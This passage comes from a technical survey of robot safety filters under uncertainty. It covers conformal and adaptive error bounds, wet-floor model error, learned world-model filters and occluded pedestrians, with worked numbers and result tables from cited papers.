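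They also simulated a robot that started in one of two equally likely areas. A filter that used the mean position collided in 46 of 100 runs, since the mean can lie between the two areas, where the robot is unlikely to be. A filter that used the single most likely particle had 42 collisions. The CVaR filter had two collisions at the 20% level and none at 5%. Another filter kept the obstacle outside a circle around the mean that was wide enough for any distribution with the same spread. It also had no collisions, but it stayed 2.45 m from the obstacle on average, compared with 1.71 m for CVaR at 5%.

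The team switched off the laser scanners on a real mobile robot so that it had to rely on odometry. As the particles representing its possible positions spread out, the safety filter kept the estimated position further from a forbidden area. The team had no independent record of the robot's true position, so they could not tell whether the robot itself stayed out.

### When the estimator is overconfident

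The main objection to all these methods is that the probabilities come from the estimator's own model. In a standard Kalman filter, the covariance formula includes the assumed noise but not the readings, so σ shrinks at the same rate whether or not the readings are right, as does the observer's error bound. If a distance sensor has the assumed noise of 10 cm but also reads 10 cm too far, 100 readings at a standstill reduce σ to 1 cm and the 1% margin to 2.3 cm. The safety filter would then allow the robot to move 7.7 cm past the wall's surface.

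A low probability can also result from knowing too little. *False confidence, non-additive beliefs, and valid statistical inference* (2016) describes this problem in satellite tracking, where noisier measurements can lower the estimated probability of a collision. If a robot seems to be heading for the centre of a post 50 cm wide and its sideways position has a σ of 10 cm, the estimated chance of a hit is 99%. With a σ of 5 m, it is 4%, which would pass a 5% limit. The 4% may be right on average, but the filter would miss most of the cases in which the robot was going to hit the post. *Satellite conjunction analysis and the false confidence theorem* (2017) concludes that no single threshold on such a probability detects impending collisions with consistent reliability. The 2023 belief filter avoids this problem by treating everything beyond a flat surface in front of the obstacle as unsafe,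 so more uncertainty always means a larger margin.

One reply to the main objection is to allow for error in the belief. Han, Vahs and Tumova (2025), in *Risk-Aware Robot Control in Dynamic Environments Using Belief Control Barrier Functions*, assume that the true probability of h falling below any given value exceeds the estimated one by at most ℓ. To enforce a 10% limit with ℓ = 4%, their filter holds the estimated risk to 6%. The designer still has to choose ℓ. If the true σ is twice the assumed one, ℓ has to be 16%, and the method then cannot enforce any limit of 16% or less. *Distributionally Robust Safety Under Arbitrary Uncertainties* (2026) also gives probabilistic guarantees when the true distribution is uncertain.

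Another option is an estimator that requires weaker assumptions about the noise. Paudel and Borquez test their method with an H-infinity filter, which treats disturbances as unknown but bounded and calculates an upper limit on the error covariance. The designer still has to specify roughly how large the disturbances are.

A belief can also cover an unknown number of hazards. *Risk-Aware Belief Control Barrier Functions over Random Finite Sets* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses particles to represent an unknown and changing number of moving objects, and tests the filter underwater. This relaxes the assumption that the filter has a complete list of hazards, but an object that the sensors never detect may still have little effect on the belief.

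Engineers can check a Kalman filter by comparing each reading with the one the filter predicted. If the differences are larger than the model implies, they can increase the assumed noise. Raising σ from 0.10 m to 0.20 m, for instance, increases the 1% margin to 0.465 m. But this check would not reveal the sensor that reads 10 cm too far, because the estimate shifts by the same 10 cm and later readings match the predictions. Detecting that error would require an independent measurement of the distance.

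## Bounds calibrated on past errors

A sensor that always reads 10 cm too far can pass a Kalman filter's internal checks, but comparing its readings with a tape measure reveals the error. Conformal prediction uses such independent measurements systematically. Engineers record the robot's estimates alongside the true values, for example from a motion-capture system, and calculate a bound from the errors. They do not have to assume that the errors average to zero or follow a particular distribution, such as a Gaussian.

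### Sorting the errors

The basic method is called split conformal prediction because it keeps the data for calibration separate from the data that trained the estimator. It has three steps:

1. Run the finished estimator on n new cases in which the true state is known.
2. Calculate the size of the error in each case and sort the errors from smallest to largest.
3. Take the error ranked ⌈(n + 1)(1 − δ)⌉ as the bound, where δ is the acceptable miss rate and the brackets mean rounding up.

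With 99 errors and δ = 0.05, the rank is 100 × 0.95 = 95, so the bound is the 95th smallest error. If that error is 8 cm, the robot driving toward the wall can use ε = 8 cm in its safety margin. If the sensor has a constant bias of 10 cm, most of the recorded errors will be around 10 cm and the bound will be at least that large.

If the new error is exchangeable with the 99 recorded ones, meaning that all orderings of the 100 errors are equally likely, then it is equally likely to have any rank from smallest to largest. It stays within the bound if it is one of the 95 smallest, which has a probability of 95%. With too few recorded errors, the required rank is higher than the number of recorded errors, and no finite bound exists. A 5% miss rate needs at least 19 recorded errors, and a 0.1% miss rate needs at least 999.

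If past and new errors are exchangeable, a new error stays within the bound with probability at least 1 − δ. This probability is averaged over possible calibration sets, so the bound from a particular set may cover fewer new errors. With 99 calibration errors, about one set in 20 gives a "95%" bound that covers less than 91% of new errors. A designer can guard against this by using a larger past error as the bound. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (Cherenson and Panagou, 2026) uses the 278th smallest of 300 values, where the basic method would use the 271st. This gives 90% confidence that the bound covers at least 90% of new cases.

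A bound calibrated on past errors may still cover far fewer errors in some situations than in others, and it may stop working when conditions change. Even an accurate bound does not guarantee that the filter will find a safe action.

### Errors at the edge of the camera's view

Suppose one robot is following another, and the leader is near the edge of the follower's camera image in 10% of cases. A bound with 95% coverage could fail in half of those cases and hold in all the others.

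Suganda and Hu (2026), in *Formation-Aware Adaptive Conformalized Perception for Safe Leader–Follower Multi-Robot Systems*, studied this problem in simulation. A wheeled robot had to follow another around an oval track and keep it within the camera's range and field of view. A neural network estimated the leader's direction, and its errors were larger and more variable near the edge of the image. Suganda and Hu therefore divided the estimated positions into three groups according to their distance from the limits, and used 450 runs to calibrate a separate bound for each group. They allowed a miss rate of 1% close to the limits, 10% further in and 45% in the middle. They then ran 100 trials with each method:

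| Bound on the perception error | Successful trials |
|---|---|
| None | 4% |
| One bound, calibrated in the middle of the view | 23% |
| One bound, calibrated near the limits | 73% |
| Three bounds | 95% |

The bound calibrated on errors from the middle of the view was too small near the edge. The bound calibrated on errors from the edge was large enough, but it often left the filter's optimisation with no solution. Raising coverage can therefore make a robot less safe, because premise 4, that a safe action is always available, fails more often.

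The theorem guarantees success in only 44% of runs, because the three miss rates add up to 56%. Suganda and Hu explain that the observed success rate was much higher because an underestimated error rarely matters when the leader is well inside the field of view. The evidence for the 95% figure therefore comes from the simulation, which used one track and one pair of robots.

### Many frames from few runs

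Because a network's errors persist from one camera frame to the next, successive frames are not exchangeable. Ten runs of 1,000 frames each provide 10,000 errors but only ten samples of the conditions. If the network fails in low sun, and each run has a 10% chance of taking place in low sun, there is a 35% chance that none of the ten runs includes it and the 10,000 errors show no sign of the problem.

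Suganda and Hu deal with this by keeping only the largest error from each run, separately for each of their three groups. Each run then counts as one case, and the bound applies to the whole run instead of a single frame. A 1% miss rate then requires at least 99 runs. If the designer instead calibrated on single frames and added up the risks, limiting the chance of any miss in 1,000 frames to 5% would require a miss rate of 0.005% per frame, and so at least 19,999 exchangeable errors.

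### When the bound changes the data

A filter with a larger bound keeps the robot further from obstacles, so the camera records different images than it did in the calibration runs. People also react to how the robot moves. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman et al., 2025) gives the example of a pedestrian crossing in front of a car. Recordings made with a slow car do not show what the pedestrian will do when the car accelerates. If a bound calibrated on those recordings is small, the planner will let the car drive faster or closer to the pedestrian, and the recordings will no longer apply.

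Their remedy is to change the bound in stages. The car starts with a radius around the pedestrian's predicted path that is large enough to be safe, such as 2 m. The team collects new data with that radius and calculates a conformal bound, q. The next radius, r, must satisfy

r ≥ q + κ|r − r_old|,

where κ limits how much the prediction errors can grow for each metre by which the radius changes. If q is 1.2 m and κ is 0.3, the next radius is 1.38 m. The extra 18 cm allows for the pedestrian behaving differently around the less cautious car. The team then collects data with the new radius and repeats the process.

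This works only if a small change in the car's driving causes a small change in the pedestrian's path. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues assume this, but it may not hold for a pedestrian deciding whether to cross. If the car approaches slightly faster, the pedestrian might wait on the kerb instead of walking, and end up several metres from where they would have been.

Cherenson and Panagou apply a similar allowance to teams of robots. In one simulation, five ground robots with laser scanners and five drones with cameras tracked a moving target. The sensors had small constant biases that the robots' estimator did not model. Each robot calculated an ellipse that should have contained the target 90% of the time, but the target was often outside it.

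The robots shared information, so their errors were not independent. Cherenson and Panagou therefore gave each mission one score for the ground robots and one for the drones. They measured the farthest the target went outside each robot's ellipse, and used the second-largest value among the five robots of each type as the score. This allows one robot of each type to exceed the bound. They recalibrated ten times, using 300 missions each time, and added an allowance for how each change in the bound affected the next set of errors.

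Coverage stayed above 90% for both types of robot. Without the allowance it sometimes fell below 90%, and it was much lower when the bound stayed fixed after the first calibration. However, the 90% applies to the group. Since one robot in five may fail even in a successful mission, the guarantee for a robot picked at random is only 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%. The method also used 3,000 missions, which would be a lot to collect with physical robots.

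The same circularity affects bounds on errors in a learned motion model. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) constructs a system that is certain to be safe during calibration but to become unsafe once the filter uses the calibrated margin. *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2026) reports a measured fall in coverage from about 95% to as little as 3% when the robot's policy changed. For filters that infer a person's intentions, Hu limits the conformal certificate to situations where the inference should be reliable.

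### Bounds that change during a run

Adaptive conformal inference updates the bound while the robot is moving. At each step, the software checks whether the latest error exceeded the bound, setting m_t = 1 if it did and 0 if it did not. It then adjusts the miss rate that it uses to choose the next bound:

δ_{t+1} = δ_t + λ(δ − m_t).

Here δ is the target, δ_t is the adjusted rate at step t, and λ sets the speed of adjustment. With δ = 0.05 and λ = 0.05, a miss lowers δ_t by 0.0475, which makes the bound larger. A step without a miss raises δ_t by 0.0025, so 19 such steps offset one miss. If misses keep occurring, δ_t drops so low that the bound becomes infinite and no error can exceed it.

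This mechanism pushes the share of misses towards 5% whatever the data look like, so the method does not need exchangeability. If δ_t starts at 5%, the share after T steps differs from 5% by at most 20/T. The share could therefore be up to 25% after 100 steps, or two seconds at 50 steps a second, and up to 7% after 1,000 steps.

The guarantee covers only this long-run share. A rule that ignored the sensors and set the bound to infinity for 19 steps and to zero on the twentieth would also satisfy it. If a delivery robot spends 5% of its time near people, the error could exceed the bound on all of those steps and the robot would still meet its 5% target. The bound also grows only after an error has exceeded it, so when the robot rolls from a dry floor onto a wet one, the first large error occurs while the bound is still small.

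*Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) uses this update in a filter called ACoFi. In ACoFi, a neural network approximates the Hamilton-Jacobi value function from camera images. Such filters usually switch to a learned safe policy at a fixed threshold, but ACoFi raises the threshold when the network has recently overestimated safety. ACoFi checks each prediction against a new value calculated from the next image.

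The team tested the filter on a simulated car that had to reach a series of goals without hitting obstacles. These are averages over 25 runs of 1,000 steps:

| Filter | Unsafe steps | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|
| None | 287.2 | 5.92 |
| Fixed threshold | 140.1 | 1.16 |
| ACoFi, 50% target miss rate | 54.1 | 0.96 |
| ACoFi, 10% target miss rate | 19.9 | 0.80 |

Both filters kept the robot from reaching most of its goals, but ACoFi had far fewer unsafe steps than the fixed threshold, with a fairly small further drop in goals reached. In a simpler driving task with random disturbances to both speed and steering, ACoFi made less difference, reducing unsafe steps from 3.4 per run to 2.4.

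Huriot and colleagues call the guarantee "soft", partly because nothing certifies that the learned safe policy is safe. Another weakness is that the filter measures error by comparing one output of the network with a later output of the same network. The paper also uses the network's value to decide which steps count as unsafe. If the network consistently failed to detect an obstacle, its successive predictions would agree, the threshold would stay low and the table would omit the unsafe steps.

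### CoCoNav in a crowd

*CoCoNav* (Guo, Ni and colleagues, August 2026) applies adaptive bounds to a robot walking among people. A neural network forecasts each tracked pedestrian's position over the next 12 time steps. The software stores every forecast and compares it with the pedestrian's tracked position when that time arrives. It keeps a separate bound for each of the 12 steps because forecasts further ahead are less accurate.

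The method calibrates a joint error, the square root of the sum of the squared errors for each person. This is always at least as large as the error for any one person, so a single bound covers everyone, but it grows with the number of people. If the forecasts for 12 people are each 10 cm off, the joint error is about 35 cm, and the robot has to allow that much for every person.

Each bound has two parts. One rises after a miss and falls slowly otherwise, much as in the basic adaptive method. The other depends on how far the number of misses so far exceeds the target, and becomes infinite if that excess gets too large.

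The planner looks for an efficient path and penalizes, but does not forbid, entering the space around people. A separate check then certifies the path only if the robot would stay at least the required clearance plus the calibrated bound away from every tracked person at all 12 steps. If the path fails, the software checks fallbacks the same way, such as slowing down, holding still or braking while turning. If they all fail, the robot brakes anyway, and the software records that it had no certified action.

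The theorem limits the share of steps on which the robot is too close to someone:

violation rate ≤ δ + r_T + B + N.

B is the share of steps on which the tracker is missing a relevant pedestrian, N is the share with no certified action, and r_T is a remainder that shrinks over time. If the target δ is 5%, B is 10% and N is 8%, the limit is 23% plus r_T. A worse detector that raised B to 30% would raise the limit to 43% plus r_T. Calibration cannot reduce B, because the software has no forecast to score for a person it has not detected.

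The remainder r_T also matters, because it shrinks only in proportion to 1/log T. If the constant that controls when the bound becomes infinite is set to 1, r_T is still 0.23 after 1,000 steps and 0.11 after a million. A smaller constant reduces r_T, but the bound then becomes infinite after fewer excess misses. While the bound is infinite, the check rejects every action whenever the robot is tracking anyone, so those steps add to N instead.

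Guo and colleagues tested the system in a simulated area of 10 m by 10 m, with people walking towards the robot, across its path or in random directions. They ran ten trials for each type of flow and number of people. The table gives the share of trials in which CoCoNav reached the goal in time, followed by the share with a collision:

| Flow of people | 4 people | 8 people | 12 people |
|---|---|---|---|
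| Towards the robot | 100%, 0% | 90%, 0% | 100%, 0% |
| Across its path | 100%, 0% | 80%, 0% | 80%, 10% |
| Random directions | 100%, 0% | 100%, 10% | 80%, 0% |

The three other planners did much worse in dense crowds. ST-Planner, which replans based on its current observations, collided in every trial where eight people walked towards the robot or across its path. MPPI, which averages many simulated paths, and ST-Planner each reached the goal in only 10% of trials where 12 people crossed the robot's path.

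ACP-MPC is the most informative comparison because it also uses adaptive conformal bounds, but its planner treats them as hard constraints. With eight people walking towards the robot, ACP-MPC completed none of its trials within the time limit and took 102 seconds on average, compared with 39 for CoCoNav. In a separate test of the calibration methods, its bounds repeatedly became infinite, which left its planner without a solution.

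Ten trials per setting are too few to establish a low collision rate, because no collisions in ten trials is consistent with a true rate as high as 26%. In the separate test, with eight people walking in random directions, CoCoNav reached the goal every time, in 29 seconds on average, while ACP-MPC succeeded in 20% of trials and took 59 seconds. But CoCoNav collided in 20% of trials and ACP-MPC in 10%. The results support the claim that CoCoNav gets through crowds faster than ACP-MPC, but they do not show that it is safer.

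In the same setting, the check after planning increased the robot's average closest distance to a person from 52 to 56 cm and the trip time from 27 to 29 seconds. A version that enforced the constraints through very high penalties took 47 seconds. The experiments do not test the theorem directly, because the paper reports collisions per trial instead of the share of steps with too little clearance, and does not give values for B or N.

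Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their calibration "trusts the prediction stage alone, ignoring perception and state-estimation noise". The bound measures the difference between where the software predicted a person would be and where the tracker later placed them. If the camera always places people 20 cm too far away, the forecast and the later position are both 20 cm off, and the errors cancel. The bound stays small, but the robot passes 20 cm closer to people than it calculates. The team also ran CoCoNav on a four-legged robot that located people with a camera and a laser scanner, but the paper gives no success or collision rates for those runs.

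## When the model of the robot's motion is wrong

A filter with a perfect state estimate can still let the robot crash if its model assumes stronger braking than the robot can achieve. This violates premise 2, that the dynamics model is right, so a better camera or a wider bound on position error does not address it.

### A wet floor

The filter on the robot driving at a wall at 1 m/s assumes that the robot can brake at 2 m/s², so it uses h = d − v²/4 and brakes fully 25 cm from the wall. On a wet floor, the wheels slip and the robot slows at only 1 m/s². It needs 50 cm to stop, so it hits the wall at 0.71 m/s. The gradual filter with α(h) = 10h starts to brake at 35 cm, but the robot still hits the wall at about 0.6 m/s.

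The shortfall grows with the square of the speed. An extra gap of 25 cm is just enough at 1 m/s. At 2 m/s the robot needs 2 m to stop instead of the 1 m the model predicts, so the same gap leaves it 75 cm short.

Unlike drifting odometry, this error is visible in the data. As soon as the robot brakes, its measured speed falls half as fast as the model predicts. h also turns negative, but by then the robot can no longer stop in time.

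*Pointwise Feasibility of Gaussian Process-based Safety-Critical Control under Model Uncertainty* (Castañeda, Choi and colleagues, 2021) simulates a similar error in a car's cruise control. The cruise control was set to 24 m/s behind a car travelling at 14 m/s, and a barrier filter had to keep a gap of at least 1.8 seconds. The filter's model used a mass of 1,650 kg, half the car's actual 3,300 kg, so a given braking force slowed the car half as much as predicted. The car broke the limit after about 7 seconds, although the filter had the exact state throughout.

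### Assuming the worst floor, or measuring the real one

The simplest remedy adds an unknown disturbance w to the model, ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u + w, and assumes that its size never exceeds w̄. In the worst case the disturbance lowers ḣ by ‖∇h‖w̄, where ∇h is the gradient of h, so the filter demands that much in advance:

L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)u + α(h(x)) ≥ ‖∇h(x)‖w̄.

For the robot, the disturbance is an error of up to 1 m/s² in its acceleration. This error can lower ḣ by v/2, and at 1 m/s the filter now starts to brake at 40 cm. That is still too late on the wet floor, where even full braking from 40 cm ends in an impact at 0.45 m/s. The extra term makes the filter command stronger braking than the robot can produce.

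The designer therefore has to change h itself. With h = d − v²/2, which assumes braking at 1 m/s², the filter intervenes at 50 cm and the robot stops in time. Solving the Hamilton-Jacobi game gives this safe set automatically if the adversary can cancel up to 1 m/s² of braking. But the robot then brakes as if every floor were wet, so at 2 m/s it has to start slowing 2 m from an obstacle even when 1 m would be enough.

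Online parameter adaptation tries to avoid this extra caution by estimating how strongly the robot can brake on the floor. The filter starts with a range of possible braking strengths, here 1 to 2 m/s², and uses the lowest. Whenever the robot brakes hard, the software compares the change in speed with the command and removes values that don't fit. Suppose it measures the speed twice, 0.2 s apart, with an error of up to 2 cm/s each time. The measured deceleration is then within 0.2 m/s² of the true value. If the measured value is 2 m/s², the filter can assume at least 1.8 m/s², which reduces its assumed stopping distance from 50 cm to 28 cm.

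Gentle braking provides little information about the floor's grip, because data from a robot that has only ever slowed at 0.5 m/s² can't show whether the floor will support harder braking. The floor can also change. If the robot is 30 cm from the wall at 1 m/s when it rolls onto a wet patch, the corrected h is −0.2, and no later update can prevent a collision. Adaptation is safe only if the designer also limits how quickly the parameter can change and keeps a safety margin to cover that change.

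### Learning the error and its uncertainty

Sometimes the designer does not know which parameter is wrong. Castañeda and colleagues learn the error in ḣ directly, with a Gaussian process. This is a method of fitting a function to data that also gives a standard deviation at each point, small near the data and large far from it. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Drive the car and record h at short intervals.
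2. Calculate how fast h really changed, and subtract the rate the model predicted. The difference is the residual.
3. Fit a Gaussian process to the residuals, which gives a mean μ(x, u) and a standard deviation σ(x, u) for any state and action.
4. Accept an action only if the model's ḣ + μ − βσ + α(h) ≥ 0.

The number β sets how cautious the filter is. Castañeda and colleagues derive a value of β that makes the bound hold with a chosen probability, provided the residual is smooth enough and the measurement noise is bounded.

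On the wet floor, the model predicts that full braking at 1 m/s adds 1 to ḣ, but the braking adds only 0.5. After several hard stops at that speed, μ is close to −0.5 and σ is small, so the filter brakes at about the right moment. The robot has never braked at 2 m/s, so σ is large at that speed and the filter keeps the robot further from the wall.

In the cruise-control simulation, the team first ran the uncorrected filter until the car broke the limit, which would have been dangerous on a real road. They then refitted the Gaussian process after each run and stopped a run whenever the filter found no acceptable action, which always happened before the car became unsafe. After seven runs and 189 data points, the filter performed almost as well as one with the true model, and the car never broke the limit.

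The filter can run out of acceptable actions because σ depends on the action as well as the state. Suppose each 1 m/s² of braking adds an estimated 0.4 to ḣ, with an uncertainty βσ of 0.3. In the worst case the filter allows for, it still adds 0.1, so hard enough braking would always satisfy the condition if the brakes had no limit. If the uncertainty is 0.5, each 1 m/s² of braking lowers ḣ by 0.1 in the worst case. The filter then finds a solution only if the robot has enough room to be safe with little or no braking.

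Castañeda and colleagues prove the general version for a robot with unlimited actuators, and their result closely resembles the rule that Dean and colleagues found for errors in the state. The added difficulty here is that the filter lacks data about strong actions and blocks those actions until it has the data.

Neural networks can also model the residual, but they do not provide a standard deviation of this kind. A common substitute is an ensemble, a set of networks trained on the same data from different random starting points. Their predictions tend to differ more on inputs unlike the training data, and the filter can widen its margin where the differences are large.

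### Filters inside a learned world model

For some hazards, nobody can write down f, g or h. A robot lifting an open bag of sweets should not spill them, but no simple equation describes how the bag moves, and no distance measures how close it is to spilling. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) builds a filter for this task using a world model, a neural network trained on recorded camera images and the actions that accompanied them. One part of the model, the encoder, compresses each image into a list of numbers called the latent state. Another part predicts the next latent state from the current one and an action.

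A classifier trained on images labelled safe or unsafe replaces the distance to the nearest obstacle. Reinforcement learning then approximates the Hamilton-Jacobi value function on sequences generated by the world model, so the filter can learn without the robot spilling more sweets. The filter reduced safety failures by 63.6% compared with an imitation-learned policy alone. *AnySafe* (2025) extends the idea by letting the user define the failure at run time with an image of what to avoid.

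In such a filter, errors in perception and dynamics merge because the encoder combines each new image with the model's prediction, so a wrong prediction distorts the state estimate. The safe set comes from the same recordings, so gaps in those recordings can break premises 1, 2 and 3 together. Nakamura and colleagues therefore limit their assurance to failures in the robot's "representation of the world".

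Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, show how a gap in training data can mislead a safety filter. They trained a world model on images of a car that had never entered a forbidden rectangle. When they used the model to predict a drive into the rectangle, the predicted car jumped to a safe spot elsewhere, so a filter would have rated the manoeuvre as safe.

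Their remedy, UNISafe, treats unfamiliarity as a failure in its own right. An ensemble predicts each transition, and if its members disagree by more than a threshold, the filter counts the result as unsafe. The value function then steers the robot away from known failures and unfamiliar situations alike. In a simulated test, a robot arm had to pull the middle block from a stack of three without toppling the top one. These are the results of 1,000 trials per method:

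| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Latent filter without uncertainty | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% |
| UNISafe, counting random noise as unfamiliarity | 54% | 18% | 28% |

The last version had slightly fewer failures, but it left more than a quarter of the trials unfinished because it also avoided transitions that were merely noisy.

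Seo and colleagues set the threshold by conformal prediction on familiar data, which limits how often the filter flags a familiar situation by mistake. They had no unfamiliar situations to calibrate on, and the method does not limit how often the filter fails to flag one.

In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) trained a world model on a simulated car with constant speed, then added a slippery zone where the car moved 1.5 times as fast. The ensemble's disagreement stayed below its threshold until the car crashed, because all its members had learned from the same normal driving and made the same wrong prediction. Huriot and colleagues' filter, which checks the value network against its own later output, also failed to react.

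Cao and Bansal instead compare the latent state that the world model predicted with the one the encoder infers from the next image. Recent differences set the radius of a region around the next prediction, and the filter uses the lowest safety value it can find in that region. In the slippery zone the difference rose sharply, and the filter steered the car away in time.

They also tested the method on a real arm that had to tip a tomato from a dustpan into a bin, replaying 20 successful and 20 failed recordings in each of three conditions. When the arm jerked the tomato out suddenly, their filter and UNISafe both prevented many of the failures, while the other two filters prevented few. When the images were ten frames (about 0.7 s) old, their filter prevented twice as many failures as the best of the other filters. The filter can respond without identifying the cause, because a state error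 such as stale images produces the same mismatch as a model error such as a slippery floor. However, an object that the encoder never represents would produce no mismatch for the filter to respond to.

Cao and Bansal say their method is reactive and gives no formal safety guarantee. They prove a limit on how often the error exceeds the radius. But with the settings for the real arm, the limit allows the error to exceed the radius on 45% of steps, plus a remainder that shrinks over time, and the limit may fail in a quarter of runs.

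### Why a calibrated margin can fail in closed loop

Kushwaha and Biron examined a filter with a much simpler learned model. A Koopman model replaces the state with a longer list of features, z, chosen so that the motion becomes nearly linear, with the next z roughly equal to Az + Bu. The filter requires the predicted h after one step to be at least (1 − η)h + ρ, where η, between 0 and 1, sets how fast h may shrink and ρ is a margin for the model's error. Designers usually set ρ to cover 95% of the one-step errors in recorded data.

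Kushwaha and Biron explain, in the current version of their May 2026 paper, why that coverage fell as low as 3% after a robot had learned a new policy. The usual recordings come from an existing policy with a little random variation added to its actions. In one case, only about 3% of the variation in the motor commands was independent of the state. If a robot always brakes equally hard at a given distance from a wall, its data do not show which effects come from braking and which come from being near the wall. The model fitted for a simulated quadrotor had one of the four motors pushing the wrong way, but it predicted well as long as the drone flew as it had in the recordings.

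Recalibrating ρ on the new policy's data restored coverage, but the margins became 5 to 13 times as large and used up most of the correction the motors could provide. Recording new data with much larger random variation worked better and raised median coverage on the quadrotor tasks to between 88% and 96%.

Even 95% coverage is a poor measure of safety, because an error matters only when the robot is close to a limit. The quadrotors were close to a limit on at most 3% of steps. A simulated running robot was close to its speed limit on 99% of steps, and with 95% coverage the barrier condition failed on 4.8% of steps.

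Kushwaha and Biron therefore propose to certify the finished robot and filter together:

1. Fix an acceptable risk per episode, such as 5%, a permitted chance of wrongly issuing a certificate, also 5%, and a list of margins from largest to smallest.
2. Run 300 new episodes with the first margin and count the unsafe ones.
3. If there are at most 8, the margin passes, and the next one gets 300 new episodes of its own.
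4. Stop at the first failure and use the last margin that passed.

The procedure can certify a margin that is too risky only if the first such margin on the list passes. A margin with a true risk above 5% has less than a 5% chance of producing 8 or fewer unsafe episodes in 300. This argument needs no assumption about the model. It also avoids the circularity in which a new margin changes the data, because each margin is tested on its own episodes.

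The procedure certified 68 of 80 policies, and none exceeded 4% unsafe episodes in a further test. For a simulated walking robot, 80% of episodes were unsafe with the calibrated margin, compared with 0.1% with the certified margins. But the average task score fell from 2,546 to 318, largely because the robot moved slowly.

The certificate covers one fixed controller under the test conditions. With the calibrated margin, a quadrotor 5% heavier than expected broke its altitude limit in every three-dimensional episode. Giving the filter the simulator's own equations for the standard drone made no difference, because the extra weight used up half the spare thrust. Certifying a stricter risk target also takes many more trials. A target of 0.1% would need 2,995 episodes without a failure, which is feasible in simulation but slow and costly on hardware.

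### How the errors compound

A filter that predicts only one step ahead gives errors little time to grow, but it can miss dangers that take several steps to avoid. In one of Kushwaha and Biron's tests, a robot in a corridor had to turn before it could push away from a wall. The one-step filter left 26% of episodes unsafe, and it could not be certified with any margin they tried.

Looking further ahead lets state error and model error build on each other. Let e be the error in the predicted state, F the fastest rate at which the motion model magnifies an error, and w̄ the largest error in the model itself. After τ seconds,

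e(τ) ≤ e(0)e^(Fτ) + (w̄/F)(e^(Fτ) − 1).

The first term is the growth in state error that the tube of van Wijk and colleagues allows for, and the second is the model error that accumulates over time. For the braking robot's half-second stop, the bound was 0.08 with an exact model, and it is 0.73 if the acceleration can also be wrong by 1 m/s².

The stopping robot is an example of this interaction. Suppose it is 5 cm closer to the wall than estimated and moving at 1.05 m/s instead of 1 m/s. On a dry floor, the position error puts its stopping point 5 cm too far forward, and the speed error adds 2.6 cm. A wet floor alone adds 25 cm. All three together add 35.1 cm, about 2.5 cm more than the sum of their separate effects, because the wet floor also doubles the effect of the speed error.

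State errors can also corrupt the learned model. The noise that made the robot's speed estimate wrong by 0.4 m/s would make the measured ḣ wrong by the same amount, which is nearly as large as the 0.5 m/s wet-floor effect that the Gaussian process is supposed to learn.

Prediction errors grow in world models too. In one simulated task, Nakamura and colleagues cut off each generated sequence after 25 steps and restarted from a recorded image, to stop the predictions from drifting too far from the data. *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) measured the drift over 50 steps in four simulated movement tasks and found that the predicted body positions moved steadily further from the true ones. When a sequence began in an unfamiliar state, disagreement within the ensemble started high but soon fell to its normal level, apparently because the predictions drifted back towards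 situations that were common in training. A filter that set its margin by that disagreement would therefore narrow the margin as the predictions got worse.

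## People and vehicles the sensors cannot see

When a child is standing behind a parked van, an object detector can list only the van, just as it would if the child were not there. The safety filter then has no constraint for the child. A better detector would not help, because the van blocks the camera's view.

*BeyondSight* (Papais, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 30% of road users in nuScenes, a public set of driving recordings, were completely unobservable at any given moment. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova, 2026) lists three collisions between October 2023 and April 2024 that each involved a Waymo driverless car and a hidden road user: a car behind a city bus, a cyclist behind a delivery truck, and a turning vehicle behind an SUV. Injuries were minor, and the reports assign no blame.

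### Stopping for someone who may be there

A filter can allow for hidden people if it treats unseen space differently from empty space. In *Safe Driving in Occluded Environments*, Wang, Jia and colleagues (2025) define the hidden region as the part of the map that is neither occupied by a known object nor visible to the sensors. The software can find this region by ray casting, or drawing lines from the sensor until each one meets an object or reaches the sensor's maximum range. The ground along the lines is visible, and the ground behind the objects is hidden.

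The set-based method then guards against everyone who might be in that region:

1. Assume that someone may be at any point in the hidden region, including its nearest edge.
2. Choose a limit on how fast they can move.
3. Grow the region outwards at that speed to get the reachable set at each future moment.
4. Allow an action only if the robot could then brake to a stop without touching the reachable set while it is still moving.

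Step 4 runs the same test as a predictive safety filter, but adds hidden people to the simulation. The test ends when the robot stops, since a person can always walk into a stationary robot.

Consider a car that takes 0.2 s to react and brakes at 7 m/s². From a speed of v, it needs 0.2v + v²/14 metres to stop. If someone could appear in its path d metres ahead, the highest safe speed is

v = 7(√(0.04 + 2d/7) − 0.2).

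The car can stop in time from a speed of up to about 9.3 m/s (33 km/h) if a person appears 8 m ahead, but only up to about 5.2 m/s (19 km/h) if the person appears 3 m ahead. If the car is travelling at 9.3 m/s and the person appears only 3 m ahead, it travels 1.9 m before the brakes act and hits the person at about 8.4 m/s.

The distance d depends partly on how close the car drives to whatever blocks its view. Suppose its path runs w metres from a row of parked vehicles, and a child might run out between them at 3 m/s. The child reaches the car's path after w/3 seconds. A car that is close enough to pass the gap within that time avoids a frontal collision by driving on. From any further away it has to be able to stop, so its stopping distance must be no longer than the distance it covers in w/3 seconds. This gives

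v ≤ 14(w/3 − 0.2).

With 2 m between the car's path and the parked vehicles, the limit is 6.5 m/s. With 1 m it is 1.9 m/s, a fast walking pace, and the child could still run into the side of the car. Drivers on ordinary streets rarely go this slowly, and designers have to decide how much delay to accept.

### Ruling out places nobody could have reached

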